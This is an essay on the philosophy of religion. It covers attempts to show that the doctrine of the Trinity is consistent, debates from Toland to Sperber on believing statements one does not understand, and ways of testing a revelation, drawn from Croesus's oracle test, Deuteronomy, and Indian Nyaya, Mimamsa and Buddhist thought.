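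This stops the short proof, but the critic can then ask why three persons who each have the divine substance are not three gods, when three people who each have human nature are three humans. Leibniz could tell the critic to prove that the cases are alike. The defender can keep asking for proofs almost indefinitely, so surviving the debate is not much of an achievement.

Antognazza raises a related difficulty with presuming anything possible until someone proves otherwise. This rule lets people presume that God is three persons or that God has no internal distinctions, and followers of any religion can use it. She argues that Leibniz could accept this because he relied on the motives of credibility to show which revelation was genuine. But then the presumption protects a doctrine from only one kind of attack, and belief in the doctrine depends on historical evidence that Leibniz thought could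 give at most moral certainty.

### Relative identity

Peter Geach, a twentieth-century British philosopher, proposed a way to keep all four sentences about the Trinity. He held that it makes no sense to ask whether two things are simply the same, only whether they are the same *something*, such as the same human being or the same apostle. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Geach's followers hold that the Father and the Son are the same God but different persons. On this view, being the same God does not imply being the same person, and someone counting would find one god but three persons.

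Everyday speech seems to contain similar cases. Two copies of *Emma* are the same novel but different physical objects. But a simpler account of this case needs only ordinary identity. The novel is one thing, the copies are two other things, and each is a copy of the novel. If we applied this account to the Trinity, the Father and the Son would be two instances of something they share, which is what worried the critics.

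Trenton Merricks objects that people do not understand claims of relative identity once they are separated from ordinary identity. If someone says that Fluffy and Spike are the same dog, listeners take this to mean that Fluffy is a dog, Spike is a dog, and Fluffy is Spike. Someone who says they are the same dog but denies the rest has not said anything clear. Most philosophers also think they understand ordinary identity very well, and would give up the Trinity before they gave up identity.

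The American philosopher Peter van Inwagen made the proposal more exact. He built a formal logic of relative identity, translated a set of statements about the Trinity into it, and proved that no contradiction follows from them under its rules. At first he took no position on whether ordinary identity exists. He later wrote that the doctrine of the Trinity is inconsistent if the standard logic of identity is correct, and he denied that ordinary identity exists.

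Van Inwagen's proof shows that the doctrine of the Trinity is consistent in his logic, but a claim with a consistent form can still be impossible because of what its words mean. "This ball is red all over and green all over" describes an impossible ball, yet no contradiction follows from its logical form alone, which is the same as that of "this ball is red and heavy". Vlastimil Vohánka made this objection by inventing a plainly impossible story whose sentences have the same form in van Inwagen's logic as the sentences about the Trinity. Van Inwagen has agreed that consistency in his system does not guarantee that the doctrine is possible.

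Jeffrey Brower and Michael Rea tried to give an example from outside theology. A bronze statue and the lump of bronze it is made of are not identical, because the lump would survive being flattened and the statue would not. Yet Brower and Rea count them as one material object. They suggest that the three persons are one God in a similar way, with the divine nature in the role of the bronze. This gives Christians an independent reason to think that things can be one without being identical. But philosophers disagree about statues too, and some deny that any object exists there besides the arranged particles.

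### Contradictions that may be only apparent

The philosopher and theologian James Anderson thinks such attempts to make the doctrine consistent have all failed. In a 2007 book, he surveyed many of them and argued that each removes the contradiction by giving up part of orthodox belief. He concluded that Christians should accept statements that seem to contradict one another and believe that the contradiction is only apparent.

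Anderson suggests that some word in these sentences has two meanings that nobody has distinguished. Suppose a woman who has never heard of time zones reads in a diary that a telephone call began at nine o'clock, and on another page that the same call began at ten. She cannot see how both could be true, but if she has good reason to trust the diarist, she may reasonably suppose there is an explanation she does not know. Anderson thinks Christians are in the same position when they read scripture.

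An apparent contradiction is normally a reason to give up a belief. Anderson answers that God is incomprehensible, meaning that people do not know everything about him. Christians should therefore not be surprised if true statements about God look inconsistent to them, and should not infer from this that one of the statements is false.

Dale Tuggy, a philosopher who rejects the doctrine of the Trinity, replied in 2011 that incomprehensibility in this sense is true but trivial. He argues that whether people face apparent contradictions depends on what God decides to tell them as well as on how great God is. A physicist understands far more than a child, but a good physicist talking to a child chooses statements that do not seem to conflict. Tuggy sees no clear reason why God would do otherwise, given the drawbacks. He adds that the contradictions may come from the theories people bring to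 scripture. He also thinks the impression of a contradiction is so strong that it will eventually undermine the belief.

Anderson answered in 2018 that he does not need to know why God would allow apparent contradictions, and that it is enough if they are "not very improbable given theism". He argued that people have to study the text to find out whether the contradictions come from scripture or from its readers. Believers can also protect themselves by supposing that the conflicting statements are only approximately true, or are the best description available to people with limited information.

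Anderson is right that a reasonable person can sometimes accept two statements without seeing how they fit together, and his defence does not require anyone to find the hidden ambiguity. But the woman with the diary can eventually learn about time zones, and she has probably checked the diarist on other matters. Also, if the statements about the Trinity are only approximately true, a believer cannot tell which parts to rely on. The approximate one might be "The Son is God", which is what Arius and his opponents disputed.

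### Contradictions that may be true

Jc Beall, a logician at the University of Notre Dame, thinks that some Christian doctrines are both contradictory and true. He began with Christ, in *The Contradictory Christ* (2021). Christians hold that Christ is fully God and fully human. According to the bookseller Abbey's description of the book, this role seems to require all of God's limitlessness and all the limits of human beings. For example, God knows everything, while a human being does not. Theologians have usually said that Christ knows everything *as God* and is ignorant of some things *as man*. Beall prefers to drop these qualifications and holds that the statement "Christ knows everything" is both true and false.

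Most logicians reject true contradictions because in standard logic everything follows from one. Suppose that Christ knows everything and also does not. Since he knows everything, the statement "Christ knows everything or the moon is made of cheese" is true. But he also does not know everything, so the second half must be true, and the moon is made of cheese. Beall uses a weaker logic that blocks the last step. If "Christ knows everything" is both true and false, it is still true enough to make the "or" statement true, so nothing follows about the moon.

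In a review of *The Contradictory Christ*, Moldenhauer (2023) reports asking Beall whether the Trinity, like the Incarnation, was a true contradiction. Beall answered "I don't know", but has since decided that it is. In *Divine Contradiction: Some Snippets* (2024), he holds that both doctrines look contradictory because some contradictions are true of God. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he thinks that the Father both is and is not identical to God, and that the same goes for the Son and the Spirit. He uses a special identity relation in which A can be identical to B, and B to C, without A being identical to C. Similarly, one shade of blue may look exactly like a second, and the second exactly like a third, though the first and third look different.

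Beall does not separate truth in philosophy from truth in theology, so his position is not the double truth that Leo X condemned. But he does deny Leo's principle that truth cannot contradict truth. He also has to say that "the Father is God" is both true and false, and critics reply that Christian tradition does not allow anyone to call it false. In a review of *Divine Contradiction*, Molto notes that philosophers disagree about whether any contradiction can be true. Someone who finds the idea absurd will probably take Beall's reading of the doctrine as an argument against Christianity.

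### When a contradiction counts against the source

Locke argued that no supposed revelation can outweigh what people plainly know. To accept a statement as revealed, people must be sure that God said it and that they have understood the words. Locke thought nobody could be as sure of both as they are of a truth they grasp directly, such as the fact that one body cannot be in two distant places at once. But he allowed a revelation to overrule a merely probable opinion if people had good evidence that the revelation came from God.

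Locke thought the mind simply sees that one body cannot be in two places at once, but this is a risky example. Lutherans believed that Christ's body is really present in the bread and wine of communion, which Christians celebrate in many places at once. Leibniz thought that Locke's rule might describe only the ordinary course of nature, and that nobody could settle the question without first explaining what a body is. People can easily mistake what they have always experienced for what must be so, so a contradiction is more serious when it depends on fewer such assumptions. The short proof about the Trinity does well by this standard because it needs only the basic rules of identity and a decision about what "is" means, though that decision is the part most open to dispute.

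An apparent contradiction can be evidence about where a message came from even if it proves nothing. Suppose someone is 95% sure that a scripture comes from God. She thinks a genuine revelation would have a 10% chance of containing a contradiction that nobody can resolve, and a human invention would have a 40% chance. If she finds such a contradiction, she should become about 83% sure. If she thinks a genuine revelation would have only a 1% chance of containing one, she should drop to about 32%. Anderson's claim that apparent contradictions are not very improbable if God exists is therefore not enough to defend the scripture's divine origin. He would also need to show that they are not much more likely in a book that people made up. Tuggy's question about why God would not speak more carefully bears on how likely a genuine revelation is to contain them.

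A contradiction may also be the interpreters' mistake rather than the source's, since Locke's reader can be wrong about what the words mean as well as about who spoke them. Many philosophers base their statement of the problem on the so-called Athanasian Creed, a Latin text by an unknown author that, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, no known council produced. Tuggy complains that they seldom ask whether the Bible teaches the same thing. A Christian who relies on the Bible alone could reject the creed as contradictory without doubting that God has spoken. Catholics would find this harder, because a council and a pope endorsed the creed in 1439.

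## How can someone believe a statement they do not understand?

Two statements can contradict each other only if both mean something, and the Irish writer John Toland argued in *Christianity not Mysterious* (1696) that a doctrine nobody can form an idea of means nothing. He asked readers to imagine a man who has infallible assurance that something called "Blictri" exists but has no idea what Blictri is. The man is no wiser than his neighbours, because he has learned only a sound and has nothing to believe.

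Toland took his test of meaning from Locke. As the philosopher Peter West explains in *Be thankful for intellectual rivals, they can sharpen your mind* (The Irish Times), Locke held that a word has meaning only if it stands for an idea. "Cat" has meaning because people can picture a cat, while "blictri" has none because it stands for nothing.

Toland added that people can believe or deny only what they can conceive, whoever is speaking. If a man says he has found a treasure, his listeners understand him, but he may be lying. If God says he formed man out of earth, they understand that too, and they can be certain of it because God cannot lie. But God's honesty cannot supply a meaning that a statement lacks. Toland also thought that an unintelligible doctrine could no more influence people's actions than a prayer in an unknown language could make them devout.

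Toland did not ask for full understanding, so pointing out that nobody fully understands God does not answer him. He said he understood the table he was writing on as well as anything, though he could not count its parts. According to *Conflicting Models of Faith* (Jakapi, 2016), Toland thought people comprehend a thing once they know its main properties and their uses.

Toland combined this with a more doubtful claim, that nobody should believe anything purely on another's word, without evidence in the thing itself. His own treasure example counts against the second claim. The listeners conceive the treasure equally clearly whether or not it exists, so their clear idea cannot justify believing in it. But someone who rejects the second claim and accepts things on trust still has to understand what they are accepting.

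Accounts differ on how openly Toland applied his test to the Trinity. *George Berkeley and the power of words* describes him as arguing specifically against the churches' positions on the Trinity and the Eucharist, while Jakapi finds that he did not explain what the test implied for the Trinity. His opponents could still infer the implications. The public hangman burned the book in Dublin, and Toland fled the country.

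### Believing a sentence and believing what it says

Suppose a truthful Finnish friend tells a traveller who knows no Finnish that the sentence "Lumi on valkoista" is true. She may reasonably believe this, and she can infer that anyone who denies the sentence in Finnish is mistaken. But she does not thereby believe that snow is white, which is what the sentence means, and she can infer nothing about snow from it.

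Most believers are better placed than the traveller, because they know the ordinary meanings of the words in their creeds. We can gauge how much they understand by asking what they can infer. For example, anyone who understands the sentence "Abraham begot Isaac" can infer that Abraham and Isaac are two different people, that Isaac is human like his father, that Abraham lived before Isaac, that Isaac had a mother, and that Abraham had a body.

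Christians infer from "The Father begets the Son" that the Father is not the Son, and that the Son has the same nature as the Father. But they refuse to infer that the Father existed first, that the Son had a mother in his divine nature, or that the Father has a body. Arius did infer that the Father existed first, and the bishops at Nicaea condemned him for it.

Believers cannot tell from the word "begets" which of these inferences to keep, so they rely on other doctrines, such as that God is eternal and has no body. They can repeat the inferences their church has approved, but they cannot safely draw a new one by thinking about what begetting is. If they reasoned that the Father must outrank the Son because fathers usually outrank their sons, they would need to ask a theologian whether that was allowed, which someone who fully understood the sentence would not need to do.

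So believers understand more of this sentence than the traveller understands of hers, but less than they understand of the sentence about Abraham. Toland's opponents needed to show that this partial understanding is enough for belief.

### Berkeley on words that guide conduct

George Berkeley's dialogue *Alciphron* (1732) is named after a free-thinker who raises Toland's objection and holds that words without ideas are nonsense. Berkeley, an Anglican clergyman who later became a bishop, had once believed much the same. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to George Berkeley*, he told the Dublin Philosophical Society in 1707 that people should not use a sign without a matching idea.

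Alciphron thinks the objection makes the evidence for Christianity irrelevant. In LibreTexts' *Seventh Dialogue*, a modernised text of this part of the book, he says that merely probable reasons cannot outweigh a proof that the religion is absurd. This seems right, because no miracle could make a meaningless sentence true.

Alciphron's example is "grace", which Christians use for the help that God freely gives people. He can find no idea that goes with the word. Berkeley's spokesman, Euphranor, begins with easier cases instead of trying to provide one. Card players use counters without thinking each time of the money they stand for, and people can use words in the same way, as long as they could supply the ideas when needed. People also understand the word "I", although Berkeley holds that no idea can picture a mind, because minds are active and ideas are passive.

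Euphranor then asks Alciphron about "force", a term Alciphron considers respectable. Alciphron defines it as whatever in bodies produces motion and other effects that people can sense. Euphranor asks him to form an idea of force itself, apart from these effects, and Alciphron finds that he cannot. Yet people use the theory of forces to design machines and predict the movements of the stars, so "force" cannot be an empty word. Euphranor concludes that words can have meaning by guiding what people do, either by giving them rules or by stirring their emotions. The doctrine of grace guides Christians in this way, and they assent to it when they let it guide them.

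This is a strong reply to the claim that every meaningful word stands for an idea. Berkeley also answered Toland's remark about the prayer in an unknown language by arguing that a person who hears that God has prepared good things "such as eye hath not seen" may work harder to deserve them without any idea of what they are.

The comparison between grace and force is less successful. A physicist can use a theory of forces to calculate how far a stone will fall in two seconds, but the doctrine of grace supports no such calculations. The doctrine encourages people, but a critic can explain this effect by their upbringing, hopes and fears without supposing that grace exists.

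Berkeley's account also raises the question of what the believer believes. Berkeley did not think that forces exist as separate things in bodies. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy concludes that when he called statements about force or grace true, he can only have meant that they guide people rightly and have good results. *Berkeley's understanding of Christian belief* (Callahan, 2018) reports a similar reading by Kenneth Pearce, in which believing in the Trinity means assenting to having one's life shaped by it. But most Christians who say that God is three persons mean that he would be three persons even if nobody's life were better for it, and a false doctrine might make people kinder than a true one.

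Berkeley's defenders can reply that he thought all language was like this. Late in the dialogue, Euphranor says that the true end of speech, science and faith is "something of an active operative nature, tending to a conceived good". According to Oxford University Press's account, this applies to everything people say, so religious statements are no worse off than others. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Berkeley kept a separate class of descriptive statements, which work roughly as Locke thought. On that reading, Berkeley showed that people can sincerely assent to a doctrine they have no clear idea of, but their assent is a commitment to live by it and falls short of believing that it describes how things are.

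### Aquinas on analogy

Aquinas started from a premise that Toland could have accepted, that people can name a thing only as far as they understand it. In *The names of God*, a question in the *Summa Theologiae*, he wrote that this is because words refer to things through the mind's conception of them. He thought people understood God a little, through created things, and that this was enough for words such as "good" and "wise" to apply to God.

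Aquinas denied that words such as "wise" mean exactly the same thing when applied to God and to people. A person's wisdom is one quality among others, distinct from her existence and her power, while Aquinas held that God's wisdom is not distinct from God in any way. But he also denied that the two meanings are unrelated, as the meanings of "dog" are when it refers to the animal that barks and to the dogfish. If they were unrelated, no argument from creatures to God would prove anything, because it would use a word in one sense in its premises and in another in its conclusion.

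He concluded that people use such words by analogy. His example is the word "healthy". An animal is healthy, medicine is healthy because it causes health in the animal, and urine is healthy because it is a sign of health. These meanings differ, but anyone who knows what a healthy animal is can see how they are connected.

Aquinas held that "God is good" means that whatever goodness creatures have exists first in God, in a higher way. He thought the same of every perfection in creatures, which is why they resemble their maker. Taken alone, the medicine example would suggest that "God is good" means that God causes goodness, as medicine causes health. Aquinas rejected that reading because God also causes bodies, and nobody concludes that God is a body. The word "good" suits what God has, although the way people use it suits creatures. By contrast, being material is part of what "stone" means,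 so people can call God a stone only as a metaphor.

If Aquinas was right that causes resemble their effects, people who say that God is good believe what they say, and not only that the sentence is true. They have some grasp of goodness, and they believe that God has it in a way they cannot picture. The reply is hard to defend if causes need not resemble their effects, because nobody could then say what connects God's goodness with human goodness.

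It is also harder to apply to the mysteries. People can reason from the goodness they have encountered towards its source. But Aquinas held that they cannot reason from creatures to the Trinity, so they could not have worked out that "begets" was a suitable word for anything in God. They have to trust that God chose a suitable comparison.

Peter Browne, an Anglican priest who answered Toland in 1697, defended this view. As Jakapi recounts, Browne reasoned that God could reveal heavenly things either by giving people new faculties or by using ideas they already had. Toland agreed that people had received no new faculties, so Browne concluded that God must have used familiar things to represent unfamiliar ones.

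Browne distinguished the meaning of the words in a revelation, the evidence that God had spoken them, and the reality they referred to. One example is the teaching that bodies "sown" in corruption will rise incorruptible. Browne said that people know what a body is, what it means to bury one, and what it would mean to raise and improve it. He thought they also have evidence that the teaching comes from God, but will not know what a risen body is like until they see one. Toland thought people already understood the resurrection. He thought Paul used "mystery" only for one detail of it, that those alive on the last day will change without dying.

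Browne's believer is like someone with a map that has no key. She can see that two triangles stand on either side of a line, without knowing whether they are hills or churches, or whether the line is a river or a road. If the mapmaker was reliable, she has learned something about the country. Similarly, a Christian can believe that something in God is related to something else in God somewhat as a son is related to a father. But Browne also said that each mystery contains something people have "no notion at all of". Without any notion of the divine side, they cannot say how the two relationships are alike, and almost any two things are alike in some way. Browne appealed to God's wisdom to show that the likeness was real.

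### Maimonides on saying what God is not

Like Toland, the twelfth-century Jewish philosopher Moses Maimonides distinguished believing a sentence from reciting it, writing in his *Guide for the Perplexed* that belief is what the mind conceives and not merely what the lips utter. But he thought that no positive description fits God, because describing God by qualities would divide something that has no parts. He concluded that people should say only what God is not or what God does. Aquinas reported that, on this view, "God lives" means that God is not like a lifeless thing.

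Maimonides argued that people can learn a good deal about a thing by learning what it is not. He imagined a man who knows that a "ship" exists but not what kind of thing it is. Other people learn in turn that a ship is not a property of something else, not a mineral, not a plant, and not a body whose parts were joined by nature. After several more denials about its shape, the last person almost has the idea of a ship.

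Maimonides introduced this story to show that negative knowledge comes in degrees. Hulatt and Hershtein argue in *Maimonides's Austere Quietism* that it cannot show this, and they think he meant it to direct readers to a different position. The story does have a problem. It works like twenty questions, in which each answer rules out some of the things the players already know about. Ten questions that each rule out half of the remaining possibilities will reduce 1,024 to one. But Maimonides did not think God was one of the kinds of thing people know about, so they could rule out every one of these and still have no idea of God.

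Aquinas also objected that people who say God lives mean more than that God differs from lifeless things. He added that the theory does not explain why some words suit God better than others. If "God lives" is only a denial, people might just as well say that God is a body, meaning that he is not mere unformed matter.

A great advantage of denials is that people understand them. Someone who says that God has no body knows what they are denying and can draw new conclusions from it, such as that God weighs nothing, so they believe what the sentence says. But the denial is a different sentence from the one they began with, and a worshipper who says that God is merciful may not be willing to exchange it for the statement that God is not cruel. The method also would not help with the Trinity, which Maimonides rejected. "The Father is not the Son" is a denial, but Christians also want to say that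 the Father begets the Son.

### "Without asking how"

Muslim theologians faced a similar problem with the Qur'an, which mentions God's hands and face and his place on the throne. Some readers took these descriptions to mean that God has a body. The Mu'tazilites, a school known for its confidence in reason, thought this absurd and read "hand" as a figure of speech for power or favour.

The Qur'an speaks of God's hands. Abu al-Hasan al-Ash'ari, who left the Mu'tazilites in the early tenth century and founded the Ash'arite school, rejected both the view that these hands are parts of a body and the view that they mean God's power. They cannot be parts of a body, because the Qur'an says that nothing is like God. In one verse, God asks the devil, Iblis, why he would not bow to Adam, whom God had created with his own two hands. Al-Ash'ari argued that "hands" could not mean power here, because God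 also created Iblis by his power, so the verse would give Adam no distinction. He concluded that people should affirm *bila kayf*, "without asking how", that God has hands.

People who know that they remember a scene, but not how, still understand what remembering is. If al-Ash'ari's followers understand "hand" in the same way, they believe what the verse says and lack only an explanation. But it is hard to say what they understand by the word. They must not infer that God's hands have fingers, take up space or are parts of him, and they must not replace "hand" with "power". That seems to leave little except the idea that God honoured Adam in creating him.

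Some later Ash'arites left the meaning of such words entirely to God and affirmed only that whatever he meant by them was true. This position is clear and humble, and it avoids the risk of imagining God in human form. But people who take it are like the traveller with the Finnish sentence, because they believe that the verse is true without claiming to believe what it says. Other Ash'arites went back to figurative readings, which gave believers something to understand but broke the rule.

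### Sperber on half-understood beliefs

The French anthropologist Dan Sperber came to the question from fieldwork among the Dorze of southern Ethiopia. In his essay "Apparently Irrational Beliefs" (1982), he describes an excited old man who asked him to kill a dragon that had a heart of gold and a horn on the nape of its neck. The man seemed sane, and Sperber wondered how he could believe such a thing.

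Sperber answered that people hold beliefs in two ways. They treat some beliefs, such as the belief that it is raining, as facts and use them freely in their reasoning. They hold others inside a further belief about why they should accept them. In "Intuitive and Reflective Beliefs" (1997), he called the first kind intuitive and the second reflective. For example, a schoolboy who has just heard of relativity may believe that whatever his physics teacher says is true, and that his teacher says space is curved. He understands both beliefs, and together they give him a good reason to accept "space is curved", although he has only a vague idea of what it means.

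This explains how Toland's opponents could be sane and even reasonable. Christians may understand exactly what it means that God does not lie and that he has revealed that he is three persons. They can then accept the sentence about three persons because of beliefs they do understand. Implicit faith, which is accepting whatever an authority teaches without knowing all of it, works the same way.

Sperber's account also explains why people seldom act on such beliefs the way they act on ordinary ones. The schoolboy doesn't allow for curved space when he throws a ball. Because he remembers the sentence along with its source, he can keep looking for a better interpretation. But the sentence may still be false, and the source untrustworthy. In a later essay, "The Guru Effect" (2010), Sperber argued that people often judge obscure statements profound because they trust the speaker and assume that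 what they can't follow must be worth the effort. Toland had earlier suspected that priests introduced mysteries for their own benefit.

The account alone shows only how people can believe that a sentence is true. But trusting a source sometimes seems to let a person believe what the sentence says. Suppose a doctor tells a woman that she has sarcoidosis, a disease she has never heard of. She tells her husband that she has sarcoidosis, and it would be odd to say she does not believe it. She uses the word to mean whatever doctors mean by it. She can also infer that she has an illness, that other people have had it, and that she should ask about treatment.

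Christians might say that they use "begets" in the same way, to mean whatever God means by it. If God did reveal the doctrine, this may be right, and they believe what he told them even though they grasp little of it. If nobody understands the word better than they do, they are relying on a meaning that does not exist. The woman can ask her doctor what sarcoidosis is and find out whether doctors understand it, but a Christian who asks a theologian what begetting is in God will be told that the theologian does not know either.

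## How can a revelation be tested by people who cannot check its content?

People who cannot check what a source tells them about one subject can sometimes check what it tells them about another. In the *Histories*, Herodotus describes how Croesus, king of Lydia in what is now western Turkey, tried this in the sixth century BC. Croesus wanted to ask an oracle whether to attack the Persians before they grew too strong, but there were many oracles, and he did not know which to trust.

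Croesus sent messengers to seven oracles, with orders to ask each one, on the hundredth day from their departure, what he was doing. That day he cut up a tortoise and a lamb and boiled them together in a bronze cauldron with a bronze lid, which he thought nobody could guess. The priestess at Delphi, who spoke for the god Apollo, replied in verse that she smelled tortoise boiling with lamb, with bronze below and above. Croesus also believed that the oracle of Amphiaraus had answered truly, though Herodotus could not find out what it had said.

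Herodotus reports that Croesus then sent both shrines lavish gifts and asked about the war. Both replied that if he marched against the Persians he would destroy a great empire. He also asked Delphi how long his dynasty would last, and the priestess told him to flee when a mule became king of the Medes, whom the Persians had conquered. Croesus was delighted, since he did not expect a mule to become king, and he attacked the Persians and lost his kingdom.

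When Croesus complained, the priestess replied that he should have asked whose empire the god meant. The mule in the prophecy was Cyrus, the Persian king, whose mother was a Mede and whose father was a Persian of lower rank. According to Herodotus, Croesus agreed that the fault was his own.

Croesus had designed his test well in one respect, since a lucky guess was very unlikely. But he already knew the answer to the test, so he could see at once what the verse meant. He did not know how the war would end, so he had nothing to check his reading of the prophecy against. Asking a second oracle did not help, because both gave the same ambiguous answer. The priestess's defence is also too easy. If a war between two empires ruins either one, "a great empire" will have fallen, so the answer gave Croesus almost no information. Herodotus was writing about a century later, and the priests at Delphi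 had an obvious interest in a version of the story in which Apollo was right.

### What one passed test shows

Even if Croesus had understood the prophecy perfectly, he would still have needed a reason to think that an oracle that knew about his cauldron also knew about the war.

Before the test, Croesus might think an oracle has a 1% chance of being reliable about everything, a 1% chance of being reliable only about things people can check, and a 98% chance of guessing. A reliable oracle of either kind would be sure to pass, while a guesser would have a 1 in 1,000 chance. Among 100,000 such oracles, 1,000 would be reliable about everything and 1,000 only about things people can check, and all of these would pass. About 98 of the 98,000 guessers would also pass. If an oracle passes, Croesus should therefore give the three possibilities odds of 1,000 to 1,000 to 98.

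| Kind of oracle | Before the test | Chance of passing | After one pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reliable about everything | 1% | 100% | about 48% |
| Reliable only where people can check | 1% | 100% | about 48% |
| Guessing | 98% | 0.1% | about 5% |

So one good test almost rules out guessing, and a second test of the same kind would reduce its probability to about 0.005%. The other two possibilities would then stand at 50% each, and a thousand more tests would not change that split, because both kinds of oracle always pass. The split is even because the starting figures were equal. If Croesus had begun by thinking an oracle nine times as likely to be reliable only where people can check as to be reliable everywhere, the tests would not have changed that ratio.

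To tell these two kinds of oracle apart, he needs evidence that one kind is more likely to produce than the other. He might wait until he can check an answer that he can't check now, but by then the war would be over. He might also find out how the oracle gets its answers. Finding one spy in the palace kitchen would be better evidence than a hundred more tests like the cauldron, because an oracle with spies there could know about the tortoise without knowing anything about next year.

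### Prophets who fail and prophets who succeed

In Deuteronomy 18:21-22, Moses expects the Israelites to ask how they can recognise a message that God has not spoken. He answers that if a prophet speaks in God's name and what he predicts does not happen, the message did not come from God. This test can expose a false prophet, but Moses does not say that a prophet whose prediction comes true must be genuine.

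The rule can take too long to be useful. In Jeremiah 28, the prophet Hananiah announces that God will break the power of Babylon within two years, while Jeremiah tells the people to submit to Babylon. The people have to choose long before the two years are up. Jeremiah replies that people can recognise a prophet of peace only when the peace arrives. He also predicts that Hananiah will die within the year, and Hananiah dies two months later. A reader who accepts the story can treat this second prediction as a quick test of a slow prophecy, much like the cauldron test.

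Prophets sometimes warned of disasters that people could avert. When Jonah told the people of Nineveh that their city would fall in forty days, they repented and God spared it. Jeremiah 18 states a general policy that God may withdraw a threat if a nation reforms, and a promise if it does evil. This policy makes moral sense, but it weakens the rule that a failed prediction exposes a false prophet, because a false prophet can always say that the people's behaviour changed God's mind.

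Deuteronomy 13:1-5 deals with a harder case. A prophet's sign comes true, and he then urges the Israelites to worship other gods. Moses tells them not to listen, because God is testing whether they love him, and to put the prophet to death. This is in effect the second row of the table, a source that is accurate where people can check it and misleading where it matters most. The Israelites are to judge the prophet by his message, which they can do without fully understanding it, because they only have to notice that it conflicts with what God has already told them.

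The Persian theologian al-Ghazali, writing in the early twelfth century, gave a similar example from arithmetic. If a man claimed that three is more than ten and turned a stick into a snake to prove it, al-Ghazali would wonder how the man did the trick but would not doubt that ten is more than three. Al-Ghazali could work out the arithmetic for himself, but the Israelites knew from an earlier revelation that they must worship only one God. The rule in Deuteronomy 13 therefore favours whichever revelation people accepted first. Paul gave Christians a comparable rule when he told the Galatians to reject even an angel from heaven who preached a different gospel. Followers of a false religion who applied such a rule faithfully would reject a true prophet.

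So the first revelation needs some other support. Maimonides argued in his law code, the *Mishneh Torah*, that the Israelites believed Moses because they had stood at Mount Sinai and heard God speak to him. Their belief did not rest on his miracles, he wrote, since anyone who believes because of a sign may still suspect sorcery. Hearing God would be a good reason for the people who were there, but later generations know about Sinai only through other people and have to decide whether to trust the report.

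### Does good medicine make a good scripture?

Philosophers in India argued for centuries about the inference Croesus had made, that a source which gives right answers when people can check them can also be trusted when they cannot. The dispute concerned the Vedas, the oldest Hindu scriptures, and what they teach about *dharma*, which covers what people ought to do, including sacrifices whose rewards come after death.

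The Nyaya school, which specialised in logic and the theory of knowledge, inferred the reliability of the Vedas from the success of medicine. According to *पौरुषेयत्वे नैयायिकाः* ("The Nyaya philosophers on authorship"), early Nyaya writers held that the sages who uttered the Vedas had also given people Ayurveda, the traditional medicine of India, and spells against snake poison. Anyone can see whether a patient recovers. If the remedies work, these writers argued, the sages were knowledgeable and wanted to help, so people should believe them about dharma too.

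Even the visible part of this test is easy to misread. Venomous snakes often bite without injecting venom, so many patients recover after a spell that does nothing. The main objection in India was that someone who is reliable about one thing may be unreliable about another. A herbalist can learn by trial and error which plants bring down a fever, but she can't learn that way which sacrifice leads to heaven.

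The argument therefore depends on how the sages knew their medicine. If they learned it from experience, its success has little bearing on their claims about heaven, but it matters a great deal if they had some extraordinary insight into all things. Nyaya writers accordingly tended to equate reliability with omniscience, so that a cure would be evidence of unlimited knowledge. But a competent herbalist could also produce a cure, and is the likelier explanation because competent herbalists are more common than omniscient sages.

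Jayanta, a Nyaya philosopher of the ninth century, gave up the claim that Ayurveda and the Vedas had the same authors. He attributed Ayurveda to human physicians such as Caraka, and the Vedas to God. Medicine then served only as an example of the general rule that a text is reliable if its author is. This is a safer use of medicine, but Jayanta then needs a separate argument that God wrote the Vedas.

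Other critics attacked the whole idea of judging statements by a speaker's trustworthiness. *Śrīharṣa Miśra's critique of Trustworthiness* (Munsi, 2017) describes the arguments of the twelfth-century philosopher Shriharsha. He held that trustworthiness cannot be a reliable test of whether a cognition is valid, and that even if it could, nobody would ever find a speaker who met the Nyaya definition. The second objection is serious for anyone who requires a trustworthy speaker to be omniscient.

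### A text with no author

The Mimamsa school, which was devoted to interpreting the Vedas, defended them by denying that they had an author. Hayes (2009) explains in *Can human beings receive knowledge from non-human sources?* that Mimamsa philosophers considered everything people compose liable to error, because every author has limited knowledge and a particular point of view. They reasoned that only a text nobody composed is sure to be free of an author's mistakes, and they held that the Vedas were such a text. They pointed out that the teachers who had handed the Vedas down remembered no author, although an author could have been forgotten.

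They joined this to a general theory of when people should believe something. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kumārila* describes an early version by Shabara, who wrote around 400. His example was an instruction that anyone who wants to go to heaven should perform a certain sacrifice. Shabara argued that people who understand this instruction may act on it unless someone shows it to be false. Showing this would require knowing of someone who performed the sacrifice and did not go to heaven, which nobody is in a position to know.

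Most readers will feel that Shabara's argument is too easy. Kumarila, a Mimamsa philosopher of the seventh century, had a better one. He argued that people must trust their ways of knowing, such as eyesight, from the start and correct them when something turns out to be false. If people first had to show that a way of knowing was reliable, they would have to use another one to do it, which would need support from a third, and so on without end. His commentators added that without this initial trust "the whole world would be blind".

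People's trust in their eyesight is partly justified by experience, because a person who misjudges a step falls over, and most people seldom fall. Teachings about life after death have never been tested in this way. Nobody has refuted them, but that would count in their favor only if somebody could have done so.

Kumarila could answer that rival scriptures do not deserve the same trust because they have authors, and authors make mistakes. He was especially hard on Buddhists who said their founder knew everything. According to *Reverberations of Dharmakirti's Philosophy*, he was the first Brahmanical thinker known to have systematically attacked the belief in an omniscient being. One of his arguments was that only an omniscient person could confirm that a teacher is omniscient, since other people can confirm only that he knows what they know.

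This argument applies to any test that people set for a mind greater than their own. It shows that people cannot establish that such a mind is omniscient by checking its answers one at a time. They might still find out that it knows much more than they do, just as a weak chess player who loses every game can learn that the opponent is much better.

### Scripture as a last resort

Buddhist philosophers accepted neither an authorless text nor an infallible author, but they still wanted to rely on the Buddha's teaching. Dharmakirti, who lived in the sixth or seventh century, worked out when they were entitled to do so.

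Tillemans (1999) explains in *Scripture, Logic, Language* that Dharmakirti and his school divided the objects of knowledge into three kinds. People can perceive some things, such as a vase, and infer others, such as that the vase will not last for ever. The rest are "radically inaccessible", such as the heavens and the detailed workings of karma, the law by which actions in one life have results in another. Dharmakirti allowed appeals to scripture only for this third kind. On every other subject, he thought that people should use perception and reasoning, and that nobody was at fault for rejecting their own school's scriptures when reason required it.

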